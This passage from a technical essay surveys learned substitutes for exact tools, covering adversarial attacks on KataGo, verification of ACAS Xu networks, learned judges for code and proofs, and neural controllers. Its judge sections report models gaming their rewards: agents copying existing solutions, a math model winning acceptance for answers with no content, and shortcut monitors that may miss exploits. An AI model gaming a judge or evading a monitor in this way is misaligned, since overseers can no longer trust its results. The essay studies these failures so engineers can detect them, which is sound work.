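| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four results come from attacks on circular groups. The December 2023 network did better with more search, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that accompanies the research, reports that the adversary won 27% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and a longer attack might have won more often. But the transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolution alone caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its misjudgements.

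The final network from the nine-round defence beat all the earlier adversaries. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it attacked.

Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to loops. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped the network from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits, but less well against larger searches.

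*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. The result is encouraging, but it measures resistance to an existing attack. KataGo's first defence did even better on that measure, then failed against an adversary trained to beat it.

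The same thing has happened repeatedly with image classifiers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of neural networks, describes a cycle in which each defence counters a particular attack and a new attack then gets past it. So after fixing a failure, engineers need to search the fixed system for failures again. They should report how many attempts they made and how much computation they used, because a short search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the system has no failures.

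Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo, after training on many more examples, now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because circular groups can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for examples to cover.

### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

A *formal verifier* tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region or to find an input that violates it. The best-known distilled policy that researchers have studied this way comes from aviation.

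ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It repeatedly chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. Its designers used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter to score each advisory in each situation. The scores fill a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for the electronics in many existing aircraft. In 2016, Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks trained on it. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the replacement consists of 45 networks totaling about 3 megabytes. Each covers one previous advisory and one range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

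*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the compressed system performed as well as the table in simulation. The researchers aimed to preserve both the table's scores and its preferred advisory, and they changed the training after looking at regions where the networks matched the table poorly. The table is finite, so engineers could compare the networks with every entry. This would still leave infinitely many inputs between the entries unchecked, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously.

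A verifier can cover all of them because of how these networks compute. Each neuron is a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 3 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2. If we treat them separately, y could be as high as 3, so the proof fails. But we can split the range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1, y equals x, which is at most 1. Above 1, y equals x − (x − 1), which is 1. The property therefore holds for every x in the range.

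Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these neurons, in six layers of 50, so checking every on-off combination could take 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues (2017) built a solver, Reluplex, that splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to. They used it to check ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. One property was that a network never selects "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. The solver proved this for all 42 networks they checked. It found inputs that violated two of the ten properties, and some checks ran out of time.

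Solvers have improved a great deal since then. α,β-CROWN, one of the leading solvers, can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. The properties it proves about them are usually narrow, such as that small changes to the pixels of one image won't change its label. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete even for simple properties of ReLU networks, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The 270-million-parameter chess student is far larger than the ACAS Xu networks, and it is also harder to specify what to prove about it. An engineer can write down when an aircraft must turn, but in most chess positions the only precise definition of a good move is the result of a search.

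### Whole encounters

Each property that Katz and colleagues checked concerns a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them, so they may still collide even if every advisory satisfies its property. A *closed-loop* analysis covers the network and the motion of both aircraft together.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them. If no chain of states led back to the start of an encounter, the rounded system was safe. Where they couldn't prove this, they made the grid finer, and eventually found encounters in which the original networks,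 without rounding, also allowed a collision.

Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and manoeuvred ideally, and the other aircraft flew in a straight line. A collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks, although a proof of safety under them would have been weak evidence about real flights. To find out whether the compression caused the collision, engineers would have to run the original table from the same starting states. If the table avoids the collision, the student introduced the failure; otherwise, the student copied it from its teacher. The result applies to an early prototype, not necessarily to later versions of the system.

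In simulated encounters, the compressed system had seemed as good as the table. Both findings can be true, because a simulation study averages over typical encounters, while the closed-loop analysis is a search for any encounter that ends badly.

### Searching inside a learned simulator

Both kinds of search need a way to predict what follows each action. Go has exact rules, and Bak and Tran used equations for the aircraft's motion. In many other fields, the only fast simulator is a neural network, which may be wrong in exactly the situations where a failure would occur.

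*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that MuZero's learned model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave. The study covered 30 agents trained on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 trained on the Atari game Breakout.

The predictions were very accurate over a step or two but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's own behaviour. They were also less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the policies the same agents learned later. An agent relying on such a model can miss a better policy because it has not yet behaved that way.

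To test how much this affects planning, He and colleagues ran MCTS inside the learned model with and without guidance from the agent's policy. They scored positions by playing random moves in the model, so that the agent's value network couldn't compensate for the model's errors. Without guidance, the search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, and on the pole task it did much worse than the same search with an exact simulator. Guidance helped partly because it kept the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model was more accurate. An unusual line of play can also expose errors in the value estimates, as it did in Hamrick and colleagues' test of breadth-first search.

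The guidance that makes such a search useful for choosing actions also makes it poor at finding failures, because it steers the search away from unusual behaviour. An adversary without the guidance explores that behaviour, but there the model may predict failures that can't happen and miss ones that can. Engineers can remove the false alarms by replaying each predicted failure in the real environment or an exact simulator. To find the missed failures, they have to collect data on the unusual behaviour and retrain the model on it, or run part of the search outside the model.

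## Replacing a checker with a learned judge

Researchers had to train an adversary to find KataGo's blind spot, but ordinary training can find the blind spots of a learned judge that replaces a checker, without anyone intending it. A coding agent or proof-writing model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including bad work that the judge overrates. A network that replaces an adviser also makes mistakes, but outside competitive games nothing steers it towards the situations where it makes them.

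To train a judge, engineers collect finished work, run the checker on every piece, and train a network to predict the verdict from the work alone. Let y be 1 for accepted work and 0 for rejected work, and let p be the judge's predicted probability of acceptance. The usual loss is

−y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

A judge that gives a program a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the program passes its tests and 2.30 if it fails. The judge's score can also rank two programs that both fail, which a pass/fail verdict can't do.

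### How selection finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model attempts a programming task many times, and 30% of its attempts are correct. The judge scores these 0.90. Another 69% are wrong, and the judge scores them 0.20. The last 1% contain errors the judge fails to detect, and it scores them 0.99. If the judge accepts anything above 0.5, it classifies 99% of attempts correctly.

Now suppose engineers draw N attempts and keep the one with the highest score. The result is correct only if the batch contains a correct attempt and no overrated one:

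P(correct) = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

| Attempts N | Kept attempt is correct | False accepts as a share of all accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 4 | 73% | 5% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

The judge is the same in every row, but a large batch almost always contains an overrated attempt, and taking the highest score selects it. With a pass/fail checker that wrongly accepted the same 1%, the engineers would choose at random among the passing attempts, and the share of false accepts would stay at 3% for any N. The example is harsh because every overrated attempt scores above every correct one. If the scores overlapped, the decline would be slower.

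Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure to the model itself. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(score/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, the overrated attempts grow from 1% to 8% of attempts, and with β = 0.02 they reach 75%. The judge would still be 99% accurate when tested on the original model's attempts.

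### SWE-RM: scoring code changes without running them

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge agents' attempts to fix reported problems in real software projects. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It reads the record of an attempt, including the agent's commands and edits, and answers YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers. The researchers labeled attempts by running tests that should fail on the faulty code and pass once an agent has fixed it.

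A judge trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a judge trained on 100,000. Some judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, as in the calculation above. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar attempts, where one mistaken high score is enough to lead the judge to choose the wrong one. The judge also needed a long context window, because only 12.5% of the attempts fit within 32,000 tokens, a common limit in earlier judges.

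Shum and colleagues measured accuracy with the *AUC*, the probability that the judge scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. SWE-RM reached 0.783 on attempts by a smaller agent and 0.768 on attempts by a larger one, so it put more than a fifth of such pairs in the wrong order. Its calibration errors were 0.051 and 0.047, respectively. The pairs mix attempts at different problems, so part of the AUC may come from recognising which problems are easy.

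The judge was still good at choosing among attempts. SWE-bench Verified is a standard test set of 500 problems. The table gives the share that each agent solved when a checker or judge picked one of 32 attempts.

| Selection method | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, which runs generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE's test-running checker | 54.6% | 67.6% |
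| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The two competing methods ran model-written tests because the real tests, which define success, are hidden from the selector. SWE-RM therefore outperformed generated tests, a weaker result than outperforming the project's own test suite.

The comparison with real tests comes from reinforcement learning. An agent trained on test results alone solved 51.8% of the problems. With tests and judge combined, it solved 54.8%. With the judge alone, it improved faster at first but ended weaker. On 500 problems, a gap of three points is only 15 problems, so it could be partly luck, but the combination also came first on four other benchmarks:

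| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On these benchmarks the judge alone did about as well as the tests alone. Much of the benefit of using both probably comes from how the researchers combined them. An attempt that passed the tests received 1 plus the judge's score, a finished attempt that failed received only the judge's score, and an unfinished one received the judge's score minus 0.5. Since the judge's score lies between 0 and 1, it affected the ranking only among attempts with the same test result, and a failing attempt could never receive more than a passing one, however much the judge overrated it.

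The last row of the table suggests that improved selection isn't enough to show that a judge is suitable for training. In an early experiment, two judges improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095 and one was three times better calibrated. Training with the better-calibrated judge went smoothly, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

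### Test suites make mistakes too

SWE-RM learned from test results, which are an imperfect measure of whether software works. Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers behind 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and discarded 45 tasks because their checkers were defective. In 35 of those 45, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

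A judge that disagrees with the tests may therefore be right. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, built a judge that doesn't learn from test results at all. One language model explores the project and writes a weighted checklist for the fix, covering points such as which files need to change and how the program should behave. Another model then marks each proposed fix against the list without running it. With 16 attempts per problem, the results were:

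| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Model that scores the fix directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Real tests (upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist closed a little over half of the gap between random choice and the real tests. Its scores had an AUC of 0.886 against those tests. Where it rejected a fix that had passed them, 54% of its objections were useful, such as those pointing out a missed root cause or an unhandled special case. The other 46% were mostly redundant or too prescriptive. GPT-5 made these ratings, so the 54% is itself a learned judge's estimate. Nobody trained an agent against the checklist in this study, so the results don't show how well it resists exploitation.

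Generated tests came last or nearly last in both comparisons. Yin and colleagues' main experiment may help explain why. They asked 19 models to write executable checkers for 222 tasks, then ran the checkers on hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. In the records the researchers analysed, around nine in ten false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. A high rejection rate for invalid solutions is therefore poor evidence that a generated checker works. Engineers should first confirm that it accepts one correct solution, then that it accepts another of a different kind.

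### Judges that a stronger model outgrows

Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays useful as the model it trains improves. Early in training, a test suite or judge separates good work from bad. Later, either nearly everything passes or the model finds ways to pass without doing good work. The evidence covers both learned judges and ordinary tests.

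The evidence on learned judges comes from web design. A judge that looked at source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model being trained learned to write more of it. The team replaced this judge with another learned judge that first operates the page in a browser and scores what happens, which gave it evidence that padding the code couldn't change. The trained model's output length then stayed stable, and its test scores rose further.

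With ordinary tests, the agent learned shortcuts, such as looking up an existing solution. The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises known shortcuts. The team updated its list of shortcuts as training revealed new ones. The figures are averages over three benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
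| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor appears to make the agent worse if we look only at the tests. But the same monitor both shaped the training and flagged shortcuts, so the first row would count any shortcut it missed as legitimate work. A separate reviewer would give a more reliable figure.

### Checking final answers in mathematics

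Many mathematics problems have a single final answer, which engineers usually check with fixed rules that compare it to a known solution. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that these rules almost never accepted a wrong answer (precision was above 99%) but rejected 14% of correct ones, mostly because of formatting differences. The problem was worse for stronger models, which solve harder questions and give answers in more varied forms.

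Adding a small language model to recheck only the rejected answers raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that small model for the job. On fixed test cases, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62. But when they used the fine-tuned judge for the training reward, the best version of the trained model reached only 55.6%. After about 450 updates, the reward rose sharply while the true accuracy, which GPT-4o estimated separately, fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to get the judge to accept answers with no mathematical content.

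The type of judge mattered more than its accuracy on fixed cases. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to mislead, probably because a deceptive answer can steer the reasoning. A judge that gave its verdict directly stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o reward throughout training. SWE-RM also answers in a single word, which may have helped it, though the rival that caused a collapse did too.

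The rules remain useful as long as they check answers first and the model rechecks only the answers they reject. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based checker matters most for answers that are hard to verify by rule.

### Training with no outside check

A model can also supply its own labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. If 20 of the 32 answers are 45, each of those gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, even if 45 is wrong.

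On two training sets, this did as well as training on the true answers. On a third and harder set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy reached with true answers, and then collapsed. The reward jumped to its maximum at the same time, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, the simplest way to agree with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two such cases in science problems, where the model worked out the correct result and then gave 0 as its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three more models.

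It is less obvious why the method works at all, since a majority vote only repeats what the model already believes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain it by looking at whole batches. Each training step adds up the changes that many problems call for. Correct labels tend to push the model in a shared direction, while wrong votes mostly push in unrelated directions and cancel. Suppose a batch has B problems, a share ε of them have wrong labels, and the individual pushes are about equally large. Then

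(error / signal)² ≈ ε · (1 + (εB − 1) · ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the average alignment between the correct pushes and ρₑ the average alignment between the errors. Take ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), the error is 22% as large as the signal with 256 problems and 6% with 4,096. If the errors share a direction (ρₑ = 0.04), it is 45% and 43%, so a larger batch hardly helps.

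Wilson and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they flipped 30% of the true labels at random, the average direction of the update did not change. When they flipped 20% according to response length, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Majority votes behaved like the random flips. A learned reward model's update had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct one, which is close but measurably short, because the model favoured the same kinds of response on every problem. The failures above also fit this account, since a judge that overrates one style of work makes the same mistake everywhere and those mistakes add up.

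The result holds for single steps, and small differences accumulate. After 20 steps, the share of test problems with a correct majority answer had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. A small set of true answers also makes self-training safer. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of the DAPO problems to decide when to stop, which kept performance near its peak. Taking the votes once from the original model, which kept the labels from drifting, also prevented the collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels deliver much less of the correct update, so they may also slow learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several other safeguards and notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

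### Proofs in ordinary language

A proof has no final answer to compare, so a checker has to assess the argument itself. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker is a small program called the kernel. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. In 2025 the leading systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so the problems no longer needed translating. But the kernel could not check these proofs, so training needed another way to judge them.

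In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for this purpose, using scores from mathematicians rather than Lean. The mathematicians gave each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had serious errors. The judge's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. It could get full reward while listing faults that weren't real, so the researchers trained a second judge to check them. This raised the second judge's average rating of the first judge's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing how well the first judge's scores matched the mathematicians'.

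Shao and colleagues then used the judge to train a model to write proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to detect, and the judge needed new labels to train on. To label each new proof, they ran the judge on it many times and used the second judge to check any fault it reported. They gave the proof the lowest score from those runs if enough faults were confirmed, and 1 if none were. In the last two rounds, this procedure entirely replaced labeling by mathematicians.

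For the hardest problems, the system kept revising until a proof passed 64 checks in a row. It solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the learned judge, graded these final proofs.

The 64 checks are not fully independent. If the judge missed a flaw 80% of the time and the checks were independent, the flaw would survive all 64 less than once in a million proofs. But a flaw that the judge can never detect survives any number of checks. If 2% of flawed proofs contain one, at least 2% of flawed proofs will pass. Similarly, a larger search did not eliminate KataGo's errors with circular groups.

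### Measured errors of proof judges

The best recent measurement of how well language models judge proofs comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten research problems in number theory that drew 228 submissions in the summer of 2026. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026) compares the verdicts of three language models with those of human experts, who rated each proof as correct, partial or seriously flawed. The models matched the experts in 66.2% of verdicts. In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model passed a proof that the experts had not passed.

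That figure is a share of all the proofs, including the correct ones, so it understates the risk. No rating covered more than 39.4% of the proofs, so between 61% and 79% were partial or flawed. The models therefore passed about 9% to 12% of the proofs they should have rejected. Giving them summaries of the proof and any supporting code lowered the overall 7.1% figure to 4.9%, but they also rejected more correct proofs, and overall agreement fell to 63.3%. These were mid-sized models, and stronger ones may do better. However, the submitted proofs did not come from a model trained to satisfy these judges, and such training could raise the error rate.

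Cost also limits which judge a team can use. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that the cheaper models tried as judges were too inaccurate or favoured proofs from certain systems.

Experts disagree with each other too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two people marked the same 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark in 58% of cases and came within one point in 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than any of the 20 models in the study reached. A judge trained on such marks learns some of this inconsistency, whereas Lean returns the same verdict every time.

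### What Lean still adds in late 2026

An error rate of 10% may be tolerable in a competition but not for an open problem, where almost all attempts fail. If 1% of proposed proofs are correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the others, then about 93% of the proofs it accepts are wrong (0.099/(0.008 + 0.099)). Models also tend to produce a proof when asked for one, even when the theorem is false. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a benchmark of false theorems on which the strongest model still produced a "proof" about 29% of the time, and it recommends a check that the prover cannot pass by winning agreement, such as a proof assistant's kernel.

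AI-assisted proofs of open problems can now be formalised and checked by a kernel. Two of the ten problems in the Ramanujan Challenge were open conjectures, and one of these received a correct formal proof, along with several other proofs that Sorani and colleagues describe only as likely correct. Much of the old reason for doing without Lean disappears when the model that finds a proof can also help formalise it.

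Lean greatly reduces how much a human has to check. According to Sorani and colleagues, a reader of a formal proof needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. Any of these can be wrong. For example, a definition may describe a slightly different object from the one in the problem, or the code may assume a result it should prove. Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In the Challenge, the researchers ran a script that listed missing steps and extra axioms, and a Lean expert compared the definitions with the problem. They found this easier and quicker than assessing the other submissions.

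A learned judge can help with that comparison, which the kernel cannot make. It can also sort through early drafts that nobody would bother to formalise, where a false accept only wastes effort. The kernel is still useful for proofs that other work will build on, because it catches errors that a judge would miss, including errors the prover learned to hide during training.

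## Keeping the tool for some cases, and auditing after removal

A team can keep its tool for part of the work, for example by letting a learned judge sort rough drafts and sending the important proofs to Lean. Other fields divide the work differently. A student can make suggestions inside a procedure that guarantees the answer, act on plans that pass a quick safety check, or handle the easy cases and leave the rest to the tool. A team that stops using the tool for decisions still needs it to check a sample of the student's work.

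### Branching, where a bad choice only costs time

An *integer program* is the problem of finding the cheapest plan within a set of linear limits when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. Solvers use *branch and bound*. They first solve the problem without the whole-number requirement, which is easy and gives a lower bound on the cost. If the solution has 2.5 trucks, they create two smaller problems, or branches, one with at most 2 trucks and one with at least 3, and treat each the same way. They discard a branch once its lower bound is no lower than the cost of the best whole-number plan found so far, and stop when no branches are left.

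Usually several quantities are fractional, and the solver has to choose which one to split on. *Strong branching* tries them all. Suppose the current bound is 100. Splitting on quantity A gives bounds of 101 and 109, and splitting on B gives 104 and 105. Strong branching multiplies the two gains, which gives 1 × 9 = 9 for A and 4 × 5 = 20 for B. It picks B, because splitting on B raises both bounds substantially and so brings both branches closer to being discarded. This method usually produces small search trees, but it requires two extra optimisations for every candidate at every split.

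In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained students to copy strong branching. They recorded 100,000 strong branching choices for each of four kinds of problem and used the same loss as the best-move chess students. The table shows how often the student matched strong branching, then average solving times in seconds on problems twice as large as those in training. The solver was SCIP, whose default rule uses strong branching early on and then switches to estimates that take less computation.

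| Problem | Match | Strong branching | SCIP default | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 65.5% | 411 | 60 | 42 |
| Combinatorial auction | 61.6% | 87 | 17 | 10 |
| Facility location | 71.2% | 214 | 156 | 121 |
| Maximum independent set | 56.5% | 1,504 | 111 | 193 |

The student made a different choice from its teacher roughly 30 to 40% of the time, yet it was the fastest on three of the four problems. Its mistakes could make the tree larger but could not make an answer wrong, because the two halves of any split together contain every whole-number plan. On independent set, the student finished only 82 of 100 runs within the one-hour limit, while the default rule finished all of them. A solver that runs out of time can usually still report its best plan so far and a limit on how far that plan is from the optimum, so the failure is visible.

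The student's own running time also matters. Gasse and colleagues found that larger networks chose slightly better but made the solver slower overall. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) instead uses formulas with at most 4% as many parameters as the graph network. On set covering, the formula matched strong branching's choice in 57.8% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the graph network. On the largest set-covering problems, the formula's trees were about a quarter larger than the network's, but it solved 69 of 100 problems within an hour. The network solved 63 with a graphics processor but only 19 on an ordinary processor, compared with 65 for SCIP's default rule.

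### Checking each plan before acting on it

*Model predictive control* (MPC) controls a machine by replanning at every step. The controller measures the machine's state, and a solver finds the best sequence of inputs for the next N steps that keeps the machine within every limit, such as a minimum distance from a wall. The controller applies only the first input before replanning. The solver can take longer than the time between steps, which is the usual reason for training a network to replace it. But the network won't match the solver exactly, and a small error near a wall can cause a crash.

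Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, began with an MPC that stays safe and stable even if every input is off by up to a margin η. A network whose error never exceeds η is then safe as well. To test this, they simulated p runs from random starting states and counted the share μ̃ in which the error stayed within η throughout. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ, the true share is at least

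μ̃ − √( ln(2/δ) / (2p) )

For a simulated chemical reactor, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. Subtracting the second term, which is 0.0087 at δ = 0.01, gives 99% confidence that the network is safe for at least 99% of starting states. The network took 3 milliseconds per input, compared with 710 for the MPC.

The bound is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't get tighter when failures are rare. About 45 runs failed, and a bound designed for rare failures would put the true failure rate below roughly 0.2%. The bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only starting states drawn the same way as the tested ones, in a reactor that follows the simulated equations.

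Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, avoided this dependence on sampled starting states by checking every plan while the machine runs. Their network outputs the whole sequence of N inputs. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It simulates the network's plan once from the current state.
2. It accepts the plan if every limit holds, if the plan ends in a region where a simple fixed controller keeps the machine safe, and if it costs no more than a backup plan.
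3. Otherwise it follows the backup.

The backup is the rest of the plan chosen one step earlier, plus one input from the simple controller. For example, if the controller accepted the inputs 5, 3 and 1, it applies the 5, and the backup is the 3, the 1 and the new input. This backup is safe because the earlier check already covered the 3 and the 1, and the new input is applied from a state inside the safe region. A controller that starts with a safe plan therefore always has a safe backup, however bad the network is.

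| Simulated system | Safe runs, network unchecked | Safe runs, with the check | Steps on which the backup ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 99.9% | 100% | 48.8% |
| Quadcopter | 84.8% | 100% | 8.2% |

The backup ran on nearly half of the reactor's steps, although the unchecked network was almost always safe. Nearly all of the rejections that triggered it were due to cost. On the quadcopter, 72.5% of rejections involved a violated state limit. The fallback rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a student is, and engineers should record the reason for each rejection.

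Hose and colleagues report that the network and the check together ran about 10,000 times faster than the solver. The speedup was this large partly because the solver was slow, starting from scratch each time. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026), the solver averaged 22 milliseconds on a quadcopter and the network with its check took 0.36 milliseconds, making it about 60 times faster. Across four simulated systems, the speedup ranged from 27 to 92 times.

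Clement and colleagues trained their networks on the cost and safety of the simulated plans, not on the solver's answers. These networks broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without the check and in none with it, and the controller with the check used 97.2% to 99.1% of their plans. The acceptance rate depended heavily on the cost test. When a plan had to cost no more than the backup, a robot arm used only 4.4% of the network's plans. Allowing a small excess cost, which shrinks as the arm nears its target, raised this to 97.1% and preserved the proof that the arm reaches the target.

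A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the network is useful, either. When a run began with a plan from the solver, following the backup alone gave a cost at most 1.6% higher than full MPC, and on the robot arm the backup did slightly better than the network. The network helped when the first plan was poor. On the arm, the backup's cost was then 71% higher than MPC's, while the checked network's was 5% higher. An evaluation of such a student should include a run with only the backup.

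The safety proof assumes an exact model of the machine and accurate measurements, so it does not cover a gust of wind or a faulty sensor. The method also needs a check that recognises bad plans with little computation, which chess usually lacks.

### Calling the tool only on hard cases

When no check of the student's answer takes little compute, the system can use that answer only if the student's confidence is above a threshold τ, and run the tool otherwise. Confidence can be the probability the student assigns to its preferred action, or a separate model's estimate of how likely the student is to be right.

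To set τ, engineers run both the student and the tool on held-out cases with known answers, say 1,000 of them. In each row, the last two columns show the results if the tool handles the cases in that row and every row below it.

| Student's confidence | Cases | Student right | Tool right | Tool calls | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.95 | 500 | 495 | 498 | 1,000 | 973 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 196 | 500 | 970 |
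| 0.60 to 0.80 | 150 | 120 | 144 | 300 | 964 |
| Under 0.60 | 150 | 60 | 135 | 150 | 940 |

A team that accepts a loss of one percentage point would choose τ = 0.80, which avoids 70% of the calls and loses 0.9 points. But the standard error on that loss is at least 0.3 points, so the true loss may well exceed one point, and the team should confirm the choice on fresh cases. The team could also choose using the break-even rule. In the second row, 200 calls produce six more right answers, so calling the tool is worthwhile there only if avoiding one error matters more than avoiding about 33 calls.

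A threshold set for one kind of question may not suit another. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) uses this method to decide when a language model can stop generating further answers to a question, with at most a 0.5% drop in accuracy. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.20 on one set of questions to 0.80 on another. *PyraMathBench* (2026) instead fixes the threshold at 0.95 and adjusts the estimate. It gives the chance that a model can do a calculation unaided as

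P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the calculation's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and θ is the model's skill, updated from its recent results. With a = 1, the model works alone when its skill exceeds the difficulty by 2.94.

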